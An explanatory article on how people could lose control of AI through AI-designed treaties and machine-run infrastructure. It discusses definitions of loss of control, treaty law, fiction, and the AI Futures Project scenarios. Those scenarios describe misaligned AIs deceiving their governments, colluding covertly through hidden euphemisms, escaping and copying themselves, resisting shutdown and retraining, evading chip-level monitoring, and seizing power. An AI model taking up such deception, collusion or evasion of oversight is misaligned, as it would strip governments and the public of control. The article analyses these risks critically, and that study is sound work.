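# Loss of human control through treaties designed by AI and machine control of resources and infrastructure

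## What it would mean to lose control through a treaty

Loss of control through a treaty is a hypothetical outcome of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In this scenario, two or more governments negotiate an agreement over a resource such as electricity, or over the chips and data centres on which AI systems run. Each delegation relies on AI advisers to work out what to ask for and to draft the clauses. The agreement puts AI systems in charge of carrying it out because the governments do not trust each other's officials to do so. Some years later, the people who signed it, or their successors, want different terms but cannot get them, because the AI systems continue to follow the old terms and nobody can run the power stations without these systems. No such treaty exists, though diplomats already use AI for smaller tasks such as summarising and drafting.

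### Control as setting and reaching goals

Whether that outcome counts as a loss of control depends on what control is, which much of the writing on AI risk leaves undefined. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants and that isn't certain to happen anyway, as the sunrise is. Getting the desired result by luck, as a lottery winner does, does not count as achieving a goal. They also distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it. For a national power grid, the entity is the country, acting through its parliament and regulator, and the system consists of the power stations, lines, control rooms, market rules and staff.

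Chin and colleagues list four things an entity needs. One is the ability to set goals and to revise them when circumstances change. A parliament that wanted cheap electricity ten years ago may now want clean electricity, and after one bad winter it may put home heating ahead of aluminium smelters. This ability can fail completely, as when a government cannot convene, or only in a single field. A treaty that permanently fixed who gets electricity would make it fail in that field, while parliament could still pass laws on everything else.

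The next requirement is a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Grid operators watch the frequency of the current, which in Europe should stay very close to 50 hertz and which falls when people draw more power than the stations supply. A person or a machine decides which station should produce more, and a valve opens. Then the operators check the frequency again. Each step can fail separately. Faulty readings will mislead competent operators, and a correct decision that arrives a minute late may be useless. Deciding well also requires a good model of the system being controlled, so a ministry that no longer understood its own grid would decide badly even with perfect data.

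The system must also have enough capacity to handle the range of conditions it may face. Chin and colleagues take this from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who in 1956 called it the law of requisite variety. A grid, for example, needs spare power stations for a freezing evening when two large plants fail together. Chin and colleagues also distinguish between what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) and what it will do under its rules and settings (its effective variety). This distinction is important for treaties because a clause that forbade a country to start its reserve plants without a machine's consent would take away their capacity even though the plants were still standing. Human skill is part of capacity too. In randomised trials that Chin and colleagues cite, people who had practised fractions with an AI assistant solved 57% of test problems once the assistant was gone, against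 73% for people who never had one. Solving fractions is very different from running a grid, and the trials measured individuals, so they show only that practising with AI can leave people less skilled without it.

Finally, the goals of the parts have to be roughly compatible with the goal of the whole. A power grid contains regional operators, power companies and dispatch software, each with its own goals. If the software minimizes only cost, it may run the lines so close to their limits that it endangers the supply it is meant to protect.

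People can have control without operating every switch themselves. When a power grid's frequency drops far enough, automatic relays cut off some customers faster than any operator could react, and nobody concludes that the country has lost control of its electricity. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who uses a dog to move a flock without directing each sheep. Control depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level, and they formalize part of this. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" if the system *s* has a high chance of bringing about the goal *g*, and "no" otherwise. An entity is in control of *g* if it has access to some *s* for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. Being in control of *g* does not imply being in control of any other goal *h*.

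Now let *g* be "the lights stay on" and *h* be "a tenth of the power moves from data centres to homes". Under a treaty that machines carry out exactly as written, a country might have reliable electricity but no say in how the power is shared out. In that case, *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes every day of the year, but *f*(*h*, *s*) = no for every system the country could get access to.

Treaties are normally a means of control. Chin and colleagues treat the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, as a case of humanity setting itself a goal. They treat the ban on CFCs as a working control loop, in which scientists detected the thinning of the ozone layer, governments banned the chemicals responsible, and the ban worked. They also note that coordinating parties' actions usually narrows what each can do alone. A state that signs a treaty gives up some freedom of action to get something it could not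 get by itself. This ordinary bargain becomes a loss of control in their sense when the parties can no longer reconsider the goal or no longer have the means to pursue a different one.

The definition's drawback is its breadth. By this standard, a lorry driver who forgets his glasses has lost some control, as has a parliament deadlocked over one bill, and Chin and colleagues accept that people have always suffered such losses. They also discuss the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. If that is true, there was little control for a treaty to take away. Chin and colleagues answer that the two theorists' alternative, shaping conditions and watching how the system responds, is very close to control. This answer seems right for a grid, since a country that can redirect its electricity is plainly in a different position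 from one that cannot. But because the definition covers both forgotten glasses and permanent subjection, it also needs a measure of how bad the loss is and how long it lasts.

### The official definitions

The best-known official definition of loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It limits the term to cases in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The report lists energy grids among the critical settings. A footnote further limits the subject to *active* loss of control, excluding the *passive* kind, in which people rely on AI for so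 many decisions that they gradually lose control.

This definition gives odd results when applied to a treaty. If the AI advisers on both sides have goals of their own and add clauses that serve them, that is clearly a loss of control. If the machines instead carry out the text faithfully, against the wishes of every government elected since, the case fits only in part. The machines are outside anyone's control and hard to dislodge, but they have undermined nothing and are doing what the signatories asked. If the machines obey the one company that owns them, the definition excludes the case because somebody is in control, although the result may be much the same for everyone else. Chin and colleagues' definition covers all three cases, because in each of them most people can no longer set the goal and reach it.

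Other bodies define loss of control differently. IST's *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes models that diverge from their authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent the harm. Under that definition, a machine that did exactly what a treaty authorised could never be out of control, even if people came to regret the treaty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a broader definition that fits the scenario better because it includes control that people passively cede, as long as there is no clear path to regaining it.

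Loss of control also varies in degree. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's wording and bases its whole scheme on the difference between regaining control being "extremely costly" and being "impossible". This difference matters for a power grid, because a country that could rebuild its control rooms over five hard winters would be in a terrible position but could still choose whether to do so.

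How loss of control is defined has some effect on who monitors for it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks. Chin's own list counts sudden and gradual loss of control as separate dangers. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has a mandate that covers loss of control, while its American counterpart concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). That review found only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios but recommended that governments keep monitoring the abilities that could make them possible. An office that monitors models for breaking their constraints may have no reason to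 examine a lawful agreement that loosens those constraints.

### How states make and keep a treaty

A treaty starts with a mandate, in which a government decides what it wants and how far its delegation may go. Most negotiators then need a document called full powers to show that they speak for their state, though the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) exempts presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers. Before the two sides meet, a government could use AI to forecast how much electricity the country will need in twenty years and what price it should accept for sharing its power lines. Chin and colleagues would call this help with setting goals, and they are wary of it because a bad strategic goal may take decades to show up, while a bad operational decision shows up quickly. There are also few past cases on which to train or test a machine that proposes strategic goals.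 They would keep AI in an advisory role at that level and leave the choice of goals to people.

Much of what matters in a treaty ends up in the annexes. An agreement on a shared power grid would need formulas for dividing electricity in a shortage, thresholds for cutting off a member, and probably software. An AI system used for drafting could compare hundreds of versions overnight and propose wording acceptable to both sides. It could also produce an annex that no delegate could understand. If the two delegations used the same model, or models able to recognise each other, the AI advisers could also collude.

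A minister's signature usually does not permanently bind the state. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it gives full consent only by ratifying, which many constitutions allow only after a vote in parliament. Ratification is a real check, as the United States showed when it signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 and never ratified it. AI would influence this process through the briefing that the minister reads and the summary that legislators read instead of the annexes. Because legislators would be relying on the summary alone, they would vote without knowing about anything it left out.

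The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state contest its consent if another negotiating state deceived it, or if it made an error about a fact essential to the bargain, unless its own conduct contributed to the error. Neither rule was written for a government misled by its own software. The other side would have done nothing wrong, and could argue that a state is responsible for its choice of advisers.

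The parties to some treaties can also change the terms after ratification without going back to their parliaments. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement behind the CFC ban, a two-thirds majority of the parties can tighten the timetable for chemicals already on the list, and the new timetable binds everyone, including those who voted against it. This procedure has worked well, and it would be a precedent for an agreement that let an AI system adjust the terms within set limits.

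Once a treaty is in force, the parties have to check on one another. Today they do this with inspectors, seals, cameras and satellite pictures. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts nuclear material and reports what it finds, and then governments argue about what to do. AI could take over the counting without changing much. A larger step would be a treaty-bound AI, a system built to obey and enforce an agreement even if a government later ordered otherwise. It would handle all the sensing, deciding and intervening. This would appeal to two governments that distrust each other, since neither could cheat by pressuring an official, but it would also make the arrangement very hard to correct.

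Withdrawal is the last safeguard, and it is often legally easy. Canada gave notice under the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011 and was out a year later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons requires three months' notice. Where a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention presumes that there is no right to leave, unless the parties meant to allow one or the nature of the treaty implies it, so an omission in the draft can matter as much as a bad clause. Canada's exit was also simple because the protocol had never run any infrastructure. A state could leave a treaty governing its power grid by sending a letter to the depositary, but someone would still have to balance supply and demand the next day.

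### Early versions of the idea

The ideas that machines might manage the economy and that rival machines might join forces are both older than any AI system that could do either. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, observed that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He added that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). In *Erewhon*, however, the machines never take control; the inhabitants have destroyed theirs as a precaution. Turing's line also can't safely be read as a sober forecast, since the article *Irony with a Point* stresses that he had in mind the intellectuals who feared for their jobs.

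A year earlier, Asimov (1950) had described something much closer to the treaty scenario in *I, Robot*. In "The Evitable Conflict", four great Machines plan production for the four Regions of a world at peace, but small errors have begun to appear. A canal in Mexico is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine has fallen behind, and there is too much steel. Stephen Byerley, the world's chief executive, visits the regional heads, and each has a local explanation. The head of the Tropic Region says of its Machine, "We could do without it, if we had to." Byerley suspects sabotage by a society of powerful men who dislike taking the Machines' advice, and he plans to outlaw the society. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that he will fail. The Machines already allow for disobedience in their calculations, and they are using the small errors to ease their opponents out of positions of influence,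 for what they judge to be humanity's good. Nobody in the story has signed away any power, and officials still hold their posts and give orders, but those orders no longer determine what happens.

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) begins, according to a plot summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, with an American president eager to hand the country's nuclear defence to a computer, despite the doubts of Charles Forbin, the scientist who built it. The rival Soviet Union then announces its own computer, Guardian. The two machines link themselves into one despite the efforts of Forbin's team, and the combined machine controls everyone else because it commands both arsenals. The agreement between the computers decides the future. In Asimov's version, machines gain control without a conspiracy between rivals, because the economy has come to depend on their good advice. Fiction is not evidence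 that either could happen, but most later arguments start from one of these two scenarios or from disagreement with both.

### Five views of the danger

Some writers expect the danger to come from the AI advisers. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, misaligned AI systems on both sides strike a bargain with each other and present it to their governments as peace. Others think people would lose control without any such plot, by handing over one task after another for good reasons until their consent no longer mattered, a process usually called gradual disempowerment. A third group expects the machines to obey, and the agreement to entrench the power of the companies or rulers they obey. Other writers argue that agreements built with AI are a safeguard, because machines that can check and keep promises would let rivals stop a race that neither can leave on its own. Sceptics expect engineers, courts,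 voters and rival states to notice a transfer of control this large and stop it long before it was complete.

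## The view that misaligned AIs would write the treaty for themselves

Two governments that distrust each other will each give up something valuable only if they believe the other will keep its word. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that writes detailed scenarios of the coming years, bases its argument on this problem. Suppose both governments have AI advisers far more capable than their own officials. They would ask the advisers to design the treaty's enforcement, because no human team could design anything as good in the time available. If the advisers are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those their developers intended, the governments may end up building a machine that enforces a bargain between the advisers. The governments would pay for it and send inspectors to check that the other side installs it too.

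The group argues through stories. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, and in both of them the United States and China sign a treaty that their AIs have arranged. A third story followed in 2026. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave the reasons for using stories in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety. People often talked about an AI takeover, in which AI systems deliberately seize power, without working out what it would look like, and a concrete story gives critics something definite to dispute. The team kept asking what would happen next, and restarted the draft many times before they found the result plausible. A story written this way can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but it gives little indication of how likely the sequence is. Lifland accepts that most of the specific details are improbable.

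### The peace deal of 2029

Both endings of *AI 2027* follow from the same beginning, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI to do AI research, so that each system helps to build a better one. China's leading company, DeepCent, is well behind until China steals one of OpenBrain's models. By the autumn of 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is misaligned. Its goals are roughly to do impressive research, gain knowledge and resources, and preserve its own power. Some researchers find signs, but no proof, that it is deceiving them, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down.

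In the first ending, the race continues. Agent-4 builds its successor, Agent-5, and gives it the aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. Late in 2027 China proposes the only treaty in this ending that people think of themselves. Its leader fears American superiority, and Chinese safety researchers have made him fear misalignment too, so he offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop while it is winning, and he sides with them.

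Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials in Washington. Only DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, understands what Agent-5 is up to, because it would do the same in its place. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. After making this deal, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and promises better ones within months. DeepCent-2 makes the same argument in Beijing. American commanders put aside their discomfort about taking people out of the loop, and both governments open special economic zones where AI plans production with little red tape. The resulting arms race in 2028 horrifies the rest of the world.

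By 2029 both countries have swarms of drones and new missiles. The AIs propose that the two sides end the build-up and that each replace its national AI with a shared successor, Consensus-1, programmed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two countries' AIs design the new system and its hardware together, so that neither government has to take the other's work on trust. International monitors watch the Americans remove the chips that ran Agent-5, and the Chinese follow a similar procedure.

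Monitors can verify which AI is running on which chip but not what that AI is trying to do, and Consensus-1 has inherited a blend of its two parents' misaligned goals. Lifland calls the agreement a "phantom deal", though it is a real compromise between two AIs that did not want to fight each other. It leaves no rival system for a suspicious government to turn to. Consensus-1 keeps expanding its factories with official permission. In mid-2030, when the remaining people have become an obstacle, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

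In this ending, the treaty comes too late to cause the loss of control. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, and Lifland also puts the point of no return at about the end of that year. By the time of the 2029 deal, officials already rely on Agent-5 for nearly every decision. The treaty makes this dependence permanent by merging the only two systems that could have opposed each other. In the other two stories, the treaty contributes much more to the loss of control.

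### The decoy treaty of 2028

In the second ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain's researchers catch copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, shut it down, and train new systems that reason in plain English so that people can read their thinking. The later models are aligned, up to and including Safer-4, a superintelligence, by which the group means an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same fault as Agent-4, but stopping to rebuild it would put the company further behind. It tries a quick fix instead, which fails, so its government has a misaligned adviser while the other government has an honest one.

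Ordinary diplomacy produces no agreement. In December 2027 diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Both countries have been developing technical means of enforcement, but neither is convinced that these would stop the other from cheating. At a summit in June 2028 some of the American delegates wear earpieces connected to Safer-4, and the Chinese bring laptops connected to DeepCent-2. The Americans say they could prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if China let them examine it. The Chinese suspect a ruse, but agree to run a series of tests designed by Safer-4 on their own machines. DeepCent-2 passes, but the result is weak evidence because DeepCent-2 has effectively been in charge of security in the data centres where the tests take place.

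In July DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without telling its own government. It does so deniably, perhaps by planting euphemisms in its public writing that only another superintelligence would understand. It admits that it cares nothing for China and will betray the Chinese population for little in return. It wants to spend the rest of time accumulating power, information and compute (the chips and data centres on which AI runs). Safer-4 and the United States are the stronger side, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources of outer space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. In exchange for a few per cent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government.

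Neither AI trusts the other, so their bargain needs an enforcer. Because they can't ask Beijing to help build one for an agreement that betrays Beijing, they negotiate a second treaty as a public decoy. The decoy gives both countries almost everything they want. A new AI, again called Consensus-1, will enforce both the public treaty and the secret one. Consensus-1 is a treaty-bound AI that also resists any attempt to retrain it. It runs on chips that can run nothing else, and once both countries have replaced most of their chips with these, a government that broke the public treaty would have to fight its own infrastructure.

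Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. The Americans would struggle to warn the Chinese even if they wanted to, because China would not trust a lie detector built by American AIs, and DeepCent-2 could sabotage a Chinese one. Both publics welcome the peace. Around 2030, protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup leads to elections and then to a world government under American control.

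By Chin and colleagues' definition, the Chinese leadership loses control when the new chips are installed, about two years before it finds out. Safer-4 does nothing to prevent this. It is honest with the White House but has no duty to China's government, so one aligned AI in the talks does not protect the people on the other side. American voters are not much better informed, because the version they hear about is the decoy.

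### Three AIs and a year without enough chips

Both endings of *AI 2027* have a single dominant company in each country, which makes a secret bargain simple to arrange. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, a research scholar who worked with the group, examines a race with more competitors. Its two main changes are that OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it and that Agent-4 no longer submits quietly when people decide to shut it down.

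One of the competitors, Elaris Labs, is slower to give up readable reasoning, and its model Elara-3 is aligned. Agent-4 expects its developers to catch it and looks for a way to escape. Copying itself to computers elsewhere would leave it with little compute and no powerful allies, so it weakens OpenBrain's defences and lets Chinese hackers steal it. At DeepCent it finds the Chinese model Deep-1, which is also misaligned. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone. They address this with something like a corporate merger, in which copies of both run throughout DeepCent's operations and neither can function without the other.

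After the President orders Agent-4's shutdown, it spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen countries begin using it. Agent-4 and Deep-2, the improved version of Deep-1, gain some control over drones and missiles and help terrorist groups make viruses. But in late November 2027 the two AIs estimate that a takeover has only a 10% chance of success, and waiting would not help because America has far more chips for improving Elara-3. They decide to provoke a crisis, knowing that they have enough leverage to negotiate a settlement if this fails. On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China hint at a nuclear response if America does not stop. America strikes back at Iran but goes no further, and the two AIs then seek a settlement.

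Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell Elara-3 that they will use every weapon they have if they must, but that they care little for Earth and will leave it alone in return for a share of everything else. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space and Agent-4 25%, while Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government, which is far stronger than any of the countries using Agent-4. Officially, the agreement is an AI arms control treaty. Consensus-1 will enforce the treaty and, once people go into space, the division of space. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, and the White House accepts. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their governments only about arms control, and the main AI powers sign by the end of the month.

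The hardware problem is a bigger obstacle in this version than in *AI 2027*. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, but the special chips that can run nothing else do not exist yet, and making enough of them will take nearly a year. Until then the parties rely on measures that inspectors can check by sight. They switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new system. Intelligence agencies search for hidden data centres and hope to keep the undeclared share below 5%. The economy is in disarray for months. The first treaty chips arrive in spring 2028. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 is running on most AI chips and a speed limit on AI development has replaced the ban.

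For several months, people could still escape by switching the data centres back on. Some of them discuss leaving the treaty, but governments take advice from their AIs, and all the AIs, including the aligned one, tell them to stay. No one has to force anybody to stay during this period, because leaving looks worse than staying and the only advisers able to judge agree. The treaty holds, other governments discover much later that their AIs betrayed them, and humanity permanently loses three quarters of space.

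### Why sign a treaty when a coup might work

In December 2027, in the race ending, Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup. It does not, because people still have nuclear weapons and could probably "pull the plug" if they tried. If it started colonising space a few years later, it would lose only a tiny fraction of the resources it could eventually reach, whereas it could lose everything in a failed coup. So it gives good advice, trades favours, and breaks rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

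Escaping from its developers also looks like a poor strategy for a misaligned AI. Much writing on the subject assumes that the AI would try this first, but Lifland explained in an interview with AXRP why his group disagrees. The leading companies own most of the powerful chips, so an escaped AI would have few to run on and would fall behind the AIs still inside. It might also get caught, which would rally people against it. An AI that stays can use the company's computers, and before long the company, and then the government, asks it for strategic decisions. Lifland thinks the best argument for escape applies to an AI that cannot pass its goals on to its successor and would lose its influence whichever way it chose.

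Either AI could also lose a war with the other, while a compromise gives both most of what they want. Acting lawfully has a further advantage, because an AI that seized land for a factory would have to defend it against soldiers, whereas land granted by a government in a special economic zone attracts investors. In the race ending, Consensus-1 expands into one region after another this way, with permission each time. A treaty is especially useful because it leads states to dismantle their own alternatives. They retire the older AIs, melt down or lock away the older chips, and hunt for anyone who has kept some.

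In this argument, the AIs wait because people could still stop them, but waiting also gives people time to discover that they are misaligned. Lifland replies that by 2028 the AIs consider that risk extremely low and are waiting mainly until they can run an economy without human help. He admits it is slightly odd for the AIs to be so confident that humans won't discover them while still unsure of their own factories, and says the team did not think hard about the exact timing.

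### A worked bargain

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the AIs in the slowdown ending reach their split through something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than a traditional negotiation. A small example shows how such a calculation works. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of the scenarios.

Two sides, A and B, want to divide a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.2. With probability 0.1, they destroy each other and both get nothing. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, where a side's gain is what the deal gives it minus what it would expect without one.

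Let *x* be A's share, and suppose first that each side values a share in proportion to its size (linear utility). War is then worth 0.7 to A and 0.2 to B, and the deal maximises

(*x* − 0.7)(1 − *x* − 0.2) = (*x* − 0.7)(0.8 − *x*).

This product is zero at 0.7 and at 0.8 and largest halfway between them, at *x* = 0.75, so A gets 75% and B gets 25%. Each gets five percentage points more than it could expect from war. Together, these gains equal the ten-point risk of mutual destruction that the deal removes.

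Now suppose that A dislikes risk. It values a share *x* at √*x*, so that half the prize is worth about 71% as much to it as the whole. B stays as it was. War is still worth 0.7 to A, which either gets everything (√1 = 1) or nothing. The deal now maximises

(√*x* − 0.7)(0.8 − *x*).

Writing *s* for √*x* and setting the derivative to zero gives 3*s*² − 1.4*s* − 0.8 = 0, so *s* = 0.8 and *x* = 0.64. A gets only 64%, and B gains eleven points without becoming any stronger, because A is more afraid of ending up with nothing. A would have accepted anything above 49%.

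The example assumes that both sides know the odds and agree about them, that the prize can be split at any point, and that war does no damage except through the risk of losing. It also assumes that the deal is binding, which is the assumption that matters most for treaties. Suppose A is growing stronger, so that in a year it would win with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.05. If they bargained then, with linear utility, A would get 92.5% and B 7.5%. B will therefore want a deal today that A cannot reopen next year, which a promise alone would not guarantee. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are in B's position in December 2027. America has just regained a narrow lead, Elara-3 is likely to pull far ahead of them, and Consensus-1 is meant to hold Elara-3 to the bargain.

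Veld uses the same point about risk. AI Futures Project describes Elara-3 as risk-averse, like the people it represents, and the two misaligned AIs as much readier to gamble, which is why they can demand more than their strength would justify. But this difference does not easily explain the size of their share. In November they estimate their chance of takeover at 10%, yet they get 75% of space. If the other 90% of outcomes were clean American victories, war would be worth 0.9 to the American side and a quarter of space only 0.5, even with the square-root utility of the example, so it should refuse the deal. It should accept only if it expects war to destroy nearly half the value of winning. Veld does say that Elara-3 wants to avoid the death and destruction of a war, and the deal leaves Earth to it. The split is therefore defensible, but it depends heavily on how terrible a war the AIs could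 threaten, which is among the most speculative parts of the story.

### What has to be true

All of these treaties require at least one powerful AI to be misaligned and to have hidden this from the people who rely on it. Lifland says this premise was the team's median view when they began, and he describes himself as generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well. He recalls that they gave the AI's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The second and third stories are more robust to this uncertainty because each includes an aligned AI, and the government on the other side of the negotiation loses control anyway. Veld, who is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues, still ended up with two misaligned systems out of three.

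The AIs also need to be extremely capable, though Kokotajlo and colleagues think they need less capability than one might suppose. In their scenario, Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying very well, and they argue that the story would still make sense if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is believable as an account of how officials come to depend on its advice, but it does not extend to the treaty itself. To write an enforcement system that secretly serves a different agreement, and have two suspicious governments examine and accept it, an AI would have to be far better at engineering than everyone who checks its work.

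A misaligned AI would also have to solve the alignment problem, which its makers failed to do. Human researchers fail to give Agent-4 the goals they intended, yet Agent-4 succeeds with Agent-5 at the first attempt, and Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 then do the same with Consensus-1. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected to Lifland that if alignment is very hard for people, it should be hard for AIs too. Lifland agreed that the two are probably related, but said that Agent-4 puts perhaps a thousand times more effort into the problem than the humans could, and that it may be easier to pass on goals a system already has than to instil different ones. In Veld's story, the AIs are only "fairly certain" that they have built their bargain into Consensus-1. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that binding a superintelligence to a treaty is impossible today and will be easy once people or machines know how to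 align one. If neither ever learns how, both the public treaty and the secret one will fail.

This view also requires that the AIs be able to work together. Lifland said that several misaligned AIs from different companies could probably cooperate, but that it was unclear and would depend on how similar their goals were. He was also unsure whether there would be one dominant AI or many. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below one half, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. If he is right about that, the race ending is probably wrong that everyone dies, but humans would still lose control.

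Finally, everything has to happen quickly. In Veld's story, less than four weeks pass between the drone strike and a signed treaty that shuts down most of the world's AI compute. Governments with ten years to negotiate could train their own experts, test an enforcement system on something small, and compare what different advisers told them. Veld writes that the course of events depends more on how fast AI improves once it starts to automate its own development than on the year this begins.

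### Doubts among the authors, and the war games

Kokotajlo published his reservations alongside Veld's scenario. He thought the sequence of upheaval and then a grand treaty within a few months was "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". The United States might have kept racing and won, or there might have been a third world war. He also conceded a flaw in his own slowdown ending, where Agent-4 gives up without a struggle when people shut it down, and he welcomed a version in which it resists.

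Veld first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which Consensus-1 upheld the interests of many nations, but he ran into problems with both. He was surprised that his final ending was so close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He could not tell whether the similarity reflected something real about the world or a lack of imagination, since he had taken the idea of Consensus-1 from that scenario. The three stories should therefore be counted as versions of one idea, written by people who know one another. Veld also thinks it just as plausible that the deal would collapse and war would follow. He wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to think through.

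Some evidence comes from the group's tabletop exercises, war games in which participants play governments, companies and AIs. Kokotajlo takes Veld's plot seriously because, he says, things like it "happen quite often" in these games, though he gives no figure. One game began with an American government already determined to lead an international pause, so a treaty was part of the set-up. In another, the person playing the AI drew its goals from a mixture of aligned and misaligned ones, which left its intentions open. Frequent treaties in such games suggest that thoughtful people under pressure see a grand bargain as a natural way out. They are weaker evidence that AIs would hide a second bargain inside it, because the AI is played by a person who has usually heard the theory.

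*AI 2027* recommends neither of its endings. The AI Futures Project sets out its preferred outcome in *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project does not think treaties are a mistake, but it fears one that arrives after people can no longer check their AI advisers' work.

### How soon they expect it

The dates in the stories were never firm predictions. When *AI 2027* appeared, its authors thought 2027 was one of the most likely single years for the arrival of AI that could do all human work, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance, were later. They then moved those medians even later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. Lifland gave his forecasts on the podcast before the 2026 change.

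Their main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A later update from the project shortened the forecasts slightly more and explained a simple way to make them. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in spring 2028 if counted from mid-2026.

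The group has also compared *AI 2027* with events, and judges that the world is moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's pace. At 75%, the milestone would arrive in mid-2027. In 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that superintelligence was probably only a few years away. All the group's current forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would not prove them wrong.

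Two of the later findings count somewhat against the treaty stories in particular. The model now accounts for the time it takes to train each improved system, which makes very rapid self-improvement less likely and so gives governments longer to examine what they are signing. AI Futures Project also judged its chapter on China largely wrong. *AI 2027* had Beijing merging its AI companies into a single national effort by mid-2026, and the group found no sign that this had happened, although it judged the story basically right that China would be about six months behind. If China stayed that far behind, it would have less to bargain with unless it stole a better model, as it does in Veld's story.

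## The view that control would drift away without any plot

In all of the AI Futures Project's stories, at least one AI hides its goals from the people who rely on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI did this. As AI replaced people in the economy, culture and the state, human influence over all three would slowly weaken, even if every machine followed its instructions. Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors, who include the computer scientists David Krueger and David Duvenaud, think the loss could be permanent and could even end in extinction.

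The argument has six steps. Governments, markets and other large systems give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees that this will continue. They do so partly because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken. AI will also be better than people at pursuing whatever a system already rewards, including things that are bad for people. Problems in one system then spread to the others. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and they may be unable to keep themselves alive.

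The argument depends mostly on its second step. A government that treats its people badly enough will run short of taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and this limits what it can do even if it never holds an election. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, using "alignment" for how far any system, human or mechanical, satisfies what people want. They think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They don't claim that it made past states kind. States have seized property and committed genocide while depending entirely on human labour, but systems that could not meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

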